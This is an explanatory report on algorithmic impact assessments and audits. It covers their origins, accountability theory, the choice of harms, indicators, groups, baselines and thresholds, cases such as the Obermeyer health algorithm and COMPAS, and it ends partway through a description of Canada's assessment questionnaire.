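# Algorithmic impact assessments and algorithm audits: how they work and how they can serve the public interest

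## What impact assessments and audits are, and where they came from

Algorithmic impact assessments and algorithm audits are used to find out how automated systems affect people and to hold someone accountable for the effects. An algorithmic system includes both the software that makes decisions about individuals or groups, or helps people make them, and the procedures around that software. Such systems screen job applicants, score defendants and help officials decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented process that sets out how a system may affect people and who must act on those effects. Organisations usually carry it out before they start using the system. An algorithm audit tests a system's behaviour or records against stated criteria or questions, usually once the system exists.

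Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and has the staff to check 2,000 claims a year for fraud. A vendor (a company that builds or sells the software) offers a program that ranks claims by how suspicious they look, so that investigators can start at the top. If the city buys it, the city becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. An impact assessment takes place before the city commits to buying, so it relies on forecasts but can stop the purchase. Officials write down which data the program uses, what happens to a family whose payments stop during an investigation, how a claimant can contest the result, whether random checks would work as well, and who must fix each problem. An audit requires a finished program. The auditor might take last year's rankings, count how many people near the top turned out to be innocent, and compare the counts for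 disabled and non-disabled claimants. The auditor can use real evidence, but by then some claimants may already have lost money.

### Two terms, four practices

People use both terms loosely. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the charity DataKind UK, separated four practices that went by the two names. The last column applies each to the city's program.

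| Practice | What it involves | When | Who usually does it | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | A narrow test of one hypothesis, from inputs and outputs | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Journalists compare rankings for claims that differ only in nationality |
| Regulatory inspection | A broad check of the system and the staff around it against law or norms | After deployment, sometimes repeatedly | Regulators, audit and compliance professionals | The data protection regulator reads records and interviews investigators |
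| Algorithmic risk assessment | A forecast of effects on society, with ways to reduce them | Before deployment, sometimes continuing | Creators or buyers of the system | Officials fill in the assessment before they sign the contract |
| Algorithmic impact evaluation | A measurement of effects on a population | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Economists compare wrongly stopped payments before and after the purchase |

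The first two are audits and the last two are impact assessments, though an impact evaluation is retrospective, like an audit. The institute's example of an impact evaluation comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where in 2016 the child welfare office began showing its call screeners a computed risk score for each child. Researchers at Stanford compared screening decisions before and after the change. They found that decisions to investigate had become moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate, with no large or consistent differences between racial or ethnic groups. A test of the score alone could not have shown these effects, because they depended on how the screeners used the score.

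A bias audit can detect bias only against the groups it tests for. An auditor who tests the city's program only for gender bias may find that it treats men and women alike, but would not know whether it treats migrants or disabled people worse.

Audits also differ in who runs them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts them by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. An organisation's own staff carry out a first-party audit, a contractor carries out a second-party audit, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation. Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm was a first-party audit, and the company dropped the algorithm after finding that it discriminated against women. ProPublica journalists carried out a third-party audit when they analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending. Insiders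 can read the code but seldom publish what they find, while outsiders publish but often have only black-box access, which means they can see a system's inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. A regulator with legal powers can get inside access and still publish its findings.

### Accountability needs someone to answer to

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes an audit as one step in a wider process, in which the audited organisation faces consequences or must otherwise act on the outcome. The wider process matters because a test result alone does not oblige anyone to act. Writers on algorithms mostly call this process accountability and borrow their definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify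 its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. In the benefits example, the city's benefits department is the actor, and a council committee or a court could be the forum.

Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only handing over information. The consequences only have to be possible, and they don't have to be formal penalties. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. Openness alone does not meet this standard, because if the city posts its assessment on a website, no particular body has to read it or ask questions about it.

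Under this definition, a voluntary self-review that a benefits department writes, reads and files itself lacks a forum. Emanuel Moss and colleagues, in Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), argue that voluntary commitments to audits and transparency have real effects but do not amount to accountability, because the people who build and run the system also judge it. This is compatible with Bovens's view that an actor may impose the duty on itself, "as in the case of voluntary audits", because where the duty comes from is separate from who receives the account. For example, a city could volunteer to submit its review to an independent ombudsman who can question officials in public, and that would meet Bovens's definition for as long as the city kept its promise.

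A harder problem is that Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, while an impact assessment is done before the system is used. The assessment can still serve accountability if it records what the city foresaw and promised, because a forum can later compare that record with what happened.

The claimants often have no formal place in this relationship. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines people who claim the forum's role anyway, by demanding explanations, remedies or changes from a system's operators. The operators may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse.

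### The environmental line

Impact assessment came to software from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, and to study the alternatives. Data & Society describes a 2014 case in which the Anadarko oil company wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko hired consultants, who surveyed the air, soil, water, wildlife and archaeological remains, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management published the consultants' statement, took public comments, and granted the permit. Although Anadarko chose and paid its own assessors, the Bureau was independent of the company and could have refused the permit.

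Courts settled early on that NEPA governs only procedure, so an agency's legal duty ends with the study. According to *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026), nobody has ever used the law to overturn the substance of an agency's decision.

Later kinds of assessment still produced a document, but the forum that judged it was often weaker. Since 2002 US federal agencies have had to publish privacy impact assessments of new systems that handle personal information, but their own staff write them and no single outside body rules on them. Oversight is stronger under European data protection law. A national authority can demand an organisation's assessment, inspect the organisation and fine it, although the organisation decides whether to publish the assessment. Human rights impact assessments had no legal backing. In 2018 Facebook commissioned one on its part in the violence in Myanmar. The consultants interviewed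 about 60 people there and made recommendations, but their report did not contain the word "refugee", although more than half a million Rohingya had fled the country. Facebook was free to ignore the recommendations, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that it later acted against some of them.

In 2017, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed impact assessments for algorithmic systems, mainly police software. The AI Now Institute drew up a framework for public agencies the next year, and Canada's government adopted its own version.

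The environmental reviews that algorithmic impact assessments were modeled on have lost their common federal rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order under which the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory office, had written those rules for every agency. The Council withdrew them that spring, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. The Council had received some 108,000 public submissions, most of them form letters, but still held that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies.

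In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the reviews themselves, by eight votes to none, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that courts must now defer substantially to agencies over these reviews, and that an agency need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. The railway's assessors therefore need not study the oil wells at one end or the refineries at the other. Public comment has narrowed as well. *Federal Agencies Roll Out New NEPA Regulations*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the amended law calls for comments on an agency's intention to write a statement, but not on the statement itself.

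These changes respond to an old complaint that the reviews delay projects without improving them. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that lower courts had turned a duty to study into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". The Supreme Court also described agencies so afraid of lawsuits that they spent more and more time on longer and longer statements. Delay is fairly easy to show, because anyone can count months and pages. It is much harder to show that reviews improve nothing, because that requires a comparison with the project the agency would have approved without a review, and a developer who moves a road or removes a well from the plan before applying leaves little record of the change. Data & Society sees value in the lawsuits, which over the decades settled what an adequate statement must contain.

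Both disputes also apply to software. The city could spend a year on a long document that changes nothing about the program. And if suspected overpayments go to a separate debt-collection agency, and assessors are allowed to leave out whatever the benefits department doesn't control, they will never count the debts.

### The two ancestries of auditing

Auditing descends from two different practices. One is the financial audit, whose modern form Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act and made company directors give their investors audited accounts. The auditor checks the company's books against a standard, with the company's cooperation. In 1997 Michael Power called this a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort.

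The other ancestor is a field experiment that social scientists have used since the 1950s to test for discrimination. They send out people, or applications, that match in everything except one characteristic. In a housing test, a Black and a white tester with the same income and the same story ask about the same flat, and the researcher records who gets a viewing. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Researchers run these tests without the cooperation of the landlord or employer, often to expose an injustice.

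A bias audit of software uses the same method. The auditor changes one attribute, holds the rest fixed and observes the output. Because the term "audit" also comes from accounting, it causes misunderstandings. When a vendor announces that its product has passed an audit, a buyer may well imagine that someone checked everything, as an accountant would, when the auditor ran one narrow test.

### A checklist of ten components

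Moss and colleagues at Data & Society compared five established kinds of assessment (environmental, fiscal, privacy, data protection and human rights) and found the same ten components in each:

1. Source of legitimacy: the law or recognised norm that gives the process its authority.
2. Actors and forum: who must account for the system, and to whom.
3. Catalysing event: what triggers an assessment, such as a purchase or a scandal.
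4. Time frame: whether it happens before or after deployment, and whether anyone repeats it.
5. Public access: who may read the assessment and the evidence behind it.
6. Public consultation: whose views the assessors must seek.
7. Method: the techniques for predicting or measuring effects.
8. Assessors: who does the work, and how independent they are of both actor and forum.
9. Impacts: the measurable stand-ins for harm that the assessment records.
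10. Harms and redress: what people actually suffer, and how they can obtain a remedy.

As of 2021, none of the algorithmic schemes examined in the paper had dealt adequately with all ten. The paper recommends no single arrangement, on the view that those with a stake in a system should work one out among themselves. That position is principled, but it offers little help to claimants who are not invited to take part.

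### Whose interests an assessment serves

The public interest in a system is the interest of the people it affects and of the wider public, as distinct from that of its vendor or deployer. In the benefits example, it has at least two parts, which can conflict. Claimants want correct decisions and no payments wrongly stopped, while taxpayers, many of whom are also claimants, want the money to reach the people entitled to it.

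The vendor wants a result that it can show to the next customer. Mökander lists marketing, public relations and readiness for regulation among the benefits of audits for companies, and adds that politicians also have a stake because they need to be seen to manage the technology. The city wants its savings and a document to point to if something goes wrong. These motives aren't sinister, but they affect which questions get into the assessment and who reads the answers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that pymetrics, which makes hiring software, marketed a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and that several of its employees had co-written. Critics accused HireVue, another maker of hiring software, of misrepresenting its audit's results, and readers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the report. Using a weak or narrow audit to claim that a system is fair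 or safe is called audit-washing.

The interests of the vendor, the city and benefit claimants often coincide. If the program wrongly accuses a claimant because it confuses two people who share a name and a postcode, all three gain when an auditor catches the error. Their interests diverge when the program works as designed. It may rank claims accurately and still send investigators to the same single mothers' homes every year. The vendor has no fault to repair, and the city may count the visits as a success. The mothers would want the assessment to cover the visits and to consider not buying the program.

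## Choosing what counts as an impact and how to measure it

The impacts an assessment records are only stand-ins for the harms people suffer. If a city stops a family's housing benefit during a fraud investigation, the harm may be missed rent and an eviction notice, but the assessment is more likely to record the share of stopped payments that the city later restored. Data & Society gives a similar example from hiring, where the impact is a gap between a program's error rates for men and women, and the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job.

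Officials need these stand-ins because they can compare percentages but not several hundred separate family crises. But an organisation can improve the number without reducing the harm. Turning a harm into a number involves five choices, and each gives the vendor or deployer a chance to do this.

| Step | A choice in the benefits example | Who is likely to make it | A choice that would flatter the program |
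|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Families go short during investigations | The benefits department | Count wrong accusations only, and ignore the strain of the visits |
| Choose an indicator | Days without payment | The department and vendor, from data they already hold | Formal complaints, which few claimants make |
| Choose the groups | Disabled people, migrants, single parents | Lawyers, and whoever designed the database | Men and women only |
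| Choose a baseline | Random checks, or no program | The department | The old system in its worst year |
| Choose a threshold | The gap between groups that forces a redesign | The vendor or auditor, where no law sets one | A figure picked after the results are in |

### Naming the harm

An impact assessment should list more than the harms caused by errors. An algorithmic system can harm people just as much when it works exactly as specified as when it fails to, a problem Data & Society calls the "specification dilemma". In face recognition, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, a night in a cell and a damaged reputation, and some demographic groups suffer more false matches than others. A perfectly accurate system would end those arrests, but it would still cause harms that no accuracy test detects. It would make it easier for a stalker to identify a stranger from a photograph, and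 people might stay away from a protest because they could be identified on camera.

A vendor has nothing to repair when its product works as designed, so it matters who gets to define the harm. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that a harm becomes an impact only when someone has a duty to measure it and answer for it, and that no one can carry out that duty until the parties agree on what to measure. For example, US environmental law makes developers answer for changes to water and soil, so assessors measure pollutants in the water and not the illness of a family downstream, even though such illness is why people care about the pollutants.

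If this is right, changing who answers to whom will change what the assessment contains. In the assessment of Facebook's part in the Myanmar violence, the company was both actor and forum. One of the impacts it listed on the right to security was that accounts spreading hate speech "may not be identified and removed". That describes a shortcoming in content moderation, which Facebook manages, rather than what happened to people in Myanmar.

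Metcalf and colleagues also describe a circular problem that they call the assessor's regress. To check that its assessment covers the harms that matter, the city has to know which harms there are to detect, but it can only learn that from the assessment. More testing won't solve this problem, so a body with recognised authority has to judge when the list of harms is complete enough.

They want regulators, companies, affected communities and independent investigators to make that judgement by consensus, because none of them knows enough alone. They reject both a list dictated by a regulator and one written by the company. Their case against the company's list is stronger, because a company that writes its own list decides what the law requires of it. A regulator's list will certainly have gaps, but claimants could hold the city to it from the first day and press for additions, whereas the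 parties may never reach a consensus if one of them gains from delay.

### Choosing the indicator

People who agree on which harm to measure must still choose a number to represent it. The best-documented case of a bad choice comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals and insurers select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The extra care is for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient will cost in the coming year. It bases this prediction on insurance claims and does not use race.

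Obermeyer and colleagues studied the risk scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

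The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether predicted costs matched real ones would have passed the algorithm. The bias arose because the link between cost and illness differed between the groups. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they faced more obstacles to getting care and so received less.

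To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of patients selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The difference shows how far the original selection was from treating equally sick patients alike, though no working algorithm produced the higher share. The researchers then trained three algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted.

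| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three measures is a defensible guide to who needs help, but choosing one over another can nearly double the number of Black patients in the top group. Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

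The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was conventional. Saving money was one aim of the extra care, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Cost data were also already on file, and cost is what the algorithm's buyers have to pay. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the bias by 84%.

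Developers may also choose a target because a model can predict it well. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a Latin American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but it predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The model could predict this outcome better than the other four candidate targets. Many children suffer severe abuse and never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise, or nobody reports the case. The score therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble those the agency has already handled. Allegheny County's child welfare score also predicted the agency's own activity, namely whether a child would be referred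 again or placed in foster care.

*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pull towards measurable effects in town planning, where assessors can easily put a figure on a development's effect on the tax base but can hardly put one on its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community.

### Choosing the groups

Comparing groups requires data that identify them. The developers of the child welfare model deliberately left out whether a child was indigenous. Eticas still found that the model predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for other children, because the remaining variables carried much of the same information. Leaving the variable out only made the difference harder to monitor.

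Some people are missing from much of the data. The same model flagged children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children. It may have failed to detect risk among migrant children, because many have no national identification number and the government's databases hold little about them. The gap is therefore not necessarily evidence of leniency towards migrants. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had trained and tested it without them.

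Results for broad groups can hide differences within them. Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, using 2,874 records from one hospital. The differences between men and women grew when the auditors also split patients by age. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the high-risk predictions for men were right, but only 39.3% of those for women. The system was also more likely to miss danger in women of that age. Finer groups are smaller, and the auditors left out minors because there were too few to analyse. The city could give the same reason for dropping any small group whose results might embarrass it, but this would be harder if it had to name the groups before seeing the results.

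In the United States, the law has shaped the choice of groups as much as statistics has. Metcalf and colleagues observe that research on algorithmic fairness has focused on the categories that employment discrimination law protects, in part because companies want to limit their liability. Single parents, or people who have moved three times in a year, may fare badly under the benefits program without prompting any legal questions.

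### Choosing the baseline

An impact is the difference between what happens with the system and what would happen without it or with an alternative. Nobody can observe both situations at once, so assessors have to imagine part of the comparison, and the result depends on the alternative they choose. If the city's investigators used to act on anonymous tips from neighbours, the program may well look fair by comparison. It may look worse compared with random checks or a letter asking claimants to confirm their details. The assessment should also consider the option of buying nothing, which a vendor has no reason to include.

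The health algorithm shows how much an audit's result can depend on the comparison it uses. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected, so they were selected more often than their share of the sample would predict, but far too rarely given how sick they were. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have found no disadvantage for Black patients.

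A measured baseline is safer than an imagined one, and the Stanford researchers could say what Allegheny County's score had changed because they compared before and after. But measurements can also be manipulated. Watkins and colleagues cite disputes over the readings that assessors take at shale gas sites before drilling starts. They also warn that when assessors add up gains and losses, a small benefit to many people can outweigh, on paper, a severe harm to a few. The city could correctly report a net saving per household even though forty families lost their homes.

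### Choosing the threshold

Two separate cut-offs must be set: the score at which the system acts, and the size of gap or error that counts as a failure.

The child welfare system suggested alerts for children in the top 5% of predicted risk. Its developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family above a randomly chosen child who was not. This figure summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, and it makes a model look better than it is when the event is rare. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated. At the cut-off in use, the model caught 73% of the children who were separated and missed roughly one in four. A caseworker who hears "94%" may reasonably set aside the case of a child without an alert, and Eticas recommended that the government tell its staff the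 73% figure.

Where to put the first cut-off depends on which mistake is worse. Robot Laura predicts a death rate of 31.2% for men, when the observed rate is 17.4%. Its makers intended this, because a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes and a missed patient may die. In the benefits example, the city loses money when it misses a fraud, but the claimant bears most of the harm from a false alarm, so a city that sets the cut-off alone will tend to set it too low for claimants.

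Eticas set the second cut-off in the Robot Laura audit by treating any ratio between groups outside the range 0.8 to 1.25 as a disparity, which is close to the four-fifths rule of US hiring law. Nobody can move a fixed limit once the results arrive, but it can still be wrong. Metcalf and colleagues recall that regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that turned out to damage children's thinking and behaviour.

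### When two fair-looking measures conflict

Parties who agree on the harm, the groups and the cut-offs may still reach opposite verdicts, because there are several ways to compare errors and it can be mathematically impossible for a score to treat groups equally on all of them. This became clear in the dispute over COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting reoffending that ProPublica audited in 2016. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating, and concluded that the score was biased. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both races, since similar shares of Black and White defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

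Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the two claims on ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, and showed why they could hold together. The explanation is an identity, which is true of any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. Northpointe's test requires it to be equal across groups.
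- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who had a low-risk rating.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who had a high-risk rating. This is the rate ProPublica compared.

The identity follows from counting people. A share p(1−FNR) of the group is rated high-risk and reoffends. For each of these people, there are (1−PPV)/PPV people rated high-risk who don't reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1−p, the share of the group who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

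Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. Its PPV is 0.6 for both groups, so it treats them identically by Northpointe's test, and its FNR is 0.35 for both. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, rated high-risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
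| Of these, rated high-risk | 217 | 173 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A person who would not reoffend is 50% more likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group than in the second. While the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, the vendor cannot equalize both error rates and still pass Northpointe's test. If it changed the score so that both groups had an FPR of 36% and kept the FNR at 35%, ProPublica's complaint would disappear, but 64% of high-risk ratings would be correct in the first group and 55% in the second. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. Some critics objected that ProPublica set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at that cut-off too.

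The same product can therefore pass a test chosen by its vendor and fail one chosen by a critic, but the choice isn't arbitrary. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and examines what each measure means for the people affected by a given use of a score. Suppose a high-risk rating adds twelve months to a sentence. In the example above, people in the first group who would never have reoffended serve on average about 1.7 months more than their counterparts in the second, which is twelve months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating led to a place on a support program instead, a false positive would do little damage, and the main concern would be the people the score missed. In the benefits program, a high score leads to an investigation, so the false positive rate among honest claimants is likely to reflect the harm much more closely than the vendor's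 preferred measure.

The base rate is also an indicator that somebody chose. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore come from closer policing of one group, and we can't find out how much by comparing error rates within the same data.

### Asking who set the objective

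Two proposals from 2026 would have assessors start earlier, with the system's purpose, or finish later, with what happened to people. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, start from the health algorithm, which they say was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want every audit of a consequential system to answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first, the auditor would have to name who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, what proxy measures they used, and what would happen without automation. The third covers burdens that an institution shifts onto others, such as the hours a claimant spends gathering documents so that the city can save on staff.

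Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that without such questions, an audit can amount to "bias laundering". An institution turns a political choice into a technical target, an auditor confirms that the system hits the target, and the choice comes back to the public with the authority of an audit. Their argument still holds, though they somewhat overstate their main example. They credit the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but that figure came from the simulated swap of patients. Retraining on chronic conditions reached 26.7%.

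Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose to "evaluate impacts, not models", judging a system by what happened to the people it scored, using records of outcomes and the experience of the communities concerned. They add that evaluators seldom need to see inside a model. Their own child welfare audit suggests otherwise, because the auditors needed unusually broad access to learn why the developers had picked the target and which children were missing from the training data. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise found the disparity in patients' health records, but needed to know what the algorithm predicted to explain and reduce it. Outcomes can reveal a harm that no test of the model would, and inside access helps to trace the cause. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also acknowledge that outcome data mostly don't exist, since developers have no incentive to collect them. Eticas carries out evaluations for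 funders, so it would benefit if funders had to pay for more of them, as the paper recommends.

The questions in both proposals are political, and critics could object that they are also hard to standardise and beyond an auditor's competence. But Watkins and colleagues argue that choosing an impact is always an ethical choice, with "no neutral endpoints", because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'. An auditor who never asks about the objective accepts the one the deployer chose. That doesn't mean the auditor should choose a different one. A city's elected council, rather than an unelected auditor, should decide whether to try to recover small overpayments to poor families.

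The worry about standards applies more to some questions than others. Two auditors with the same data should calculate the same false positive rate, but they may never agree on whether a welfare policy is too harsh. They could still agree on whether the city's files name the person who chose the target, record any alternatives, and include a contract that lets the city leave. Outcomes are harder to assess because they have many causes. A family may fall behind on rent because the city stopped its benefit, a parent lost a job, or both. Separating the two causes takes a comparison group and probably a year or more, so a small council could not do it for every program it buys.

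Testing a different objective was ordinary statistical work for Obermeyer's team, which included people from medicine, public health and economics. A computer scientist working alone might not have known which illnesses to count. The team could also judge the target against a stated purpose, helping patients with complex needs. When people dispute the purpose itself, an auditor can only show what each option would do. For the benefits program, the auditor could rank last year's claims twice, once by predicted overpayment and once by predicted deliberate fraud, then give the council committee both lists with a count of the families who appear on only one.

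## Questionnaires that score a government system before use

An auditor needs a working program to rank last year's claims under two objectives, and by then the city has usually paid for it. Governments can instead make officials answer questions about a system before they buy or build it. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published a design for doing this in public agencies. Canada's federal government requires officials to fill in a questionnaire, and a formula turns their answers into a risk level.

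### The AI Now design

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, set out the AI Now design, which has seven parts:

1. Review before purchase: the agency publishes its documents and takes comments before it commits to a system.
2. Public notice: it publishes its definition of an automated decision system, and describes each one it uses or plans to use.
3. Self-assessment: it looks for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and explains how it will deal with them.
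4. Researcher access: it publishes a plan to let outside researchers examine the system, for example within six months of launch.
5. Comment period: members of the public respond, and can put forward evidence that the agency overlooked.
6. Right to challenge: if the agency breaks the rules or misses a serious problem, people can go to an oversight body or a court.
7. Renewal: the agency repeats the process on a schedule, for example every two years, with new chances to comment and challenge.

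Too broad a definition would make officials assess a spell-checker. But an agency could also define its systems so narrowly that it leaves out the software that assigns children to schools, or avoids the process altogether. Even an agency that believes it has no such systems must therefore publish its definition so that outsiders can dispute it.

Starting early gives the agency bargaining power. If a vendor refuses outside testing by claiming trade secrecy, the agency finds out while it can still choose another product. Reisman and colleagues also want the review to cover systems that agencies use without buying. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its software to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

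Researchers need access because an explanation of one decision cannot show a pattern across thousands. When New York police used "stop and frisk", over 80% of the people they stopped were Black or Latino men, which an account of any single stop would not have shown.

The right to challenge lets the people affected themselves bring the agency before a forum, in Bovens's sense. Reisman and colleagues worried that agencies would otherwise tick a box and forget the assessment, so they wanted a successful challenge to be able to keep a system out of use. They acknowledged that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and suggested public funding for an oversight body and for auditors' fees. Their design is a proposal, so it will tend to look better than it should when compared with a scheme that real departments have to operate.

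### How Canada's questionnaire produces a score

Canada's rules come from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for managing federal departments, and its staff, the Secretariat. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials began drafting the rules in October 2017, six months before AI Now published its design, and all new systems have had to comply since April 2020.

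The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision, such as granting a visa or stopping a benefit, affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system can be as simple as a set of fixed rules. Before a system goes into use, a senior official in the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results.

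The first version of the form, preserved as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 106. Of these, 65 add to a raw impact score and 41 to a mitigation score, which measures what the department is doing about the risks.

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points | What officials describe |
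|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why they want to automate, whom the program serves, whether it needs new legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who developed it, who is responsible for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns during use, how it uses protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The decision that the system makes or supports |
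| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, equality, health, income and the environment, and how lasting and reversible they are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, steps to reduce bias |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom they consulted, and what they will do about any concerns |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, reasons for decisions, recourse, privacy |
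| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the system's current score equals its raw impact score. At 80% or more, which takes 62 of the 77 points, the formula deducts 15% from the raw score. The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Scores up to 25% fall in Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% in Level II (moderate), up to 75% in Level III (high), and above 75% in Level IV (very high).

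Because the formula adds everything together, a low score in one part can offset a high score in another. A system with all 52 points for impact, all 8 for the decision and none for anything else would have 60 points, or 36%, and would count as moderate. No real system would score zero on all the other parts, but the level depends on much more than what happens to people. The questions about data, for example, are worth more points than those about impact.

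Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. On a mitigation question this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On a risk question it can understate the risk, because a department that buys a closed product and can't find out whether it learns during use gets a lower score than one that finds out its product does.

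### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties in the directive's 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025. The peer review guide from the Government of Canada (2025) has the same minimum of one expert at Levels II and III.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
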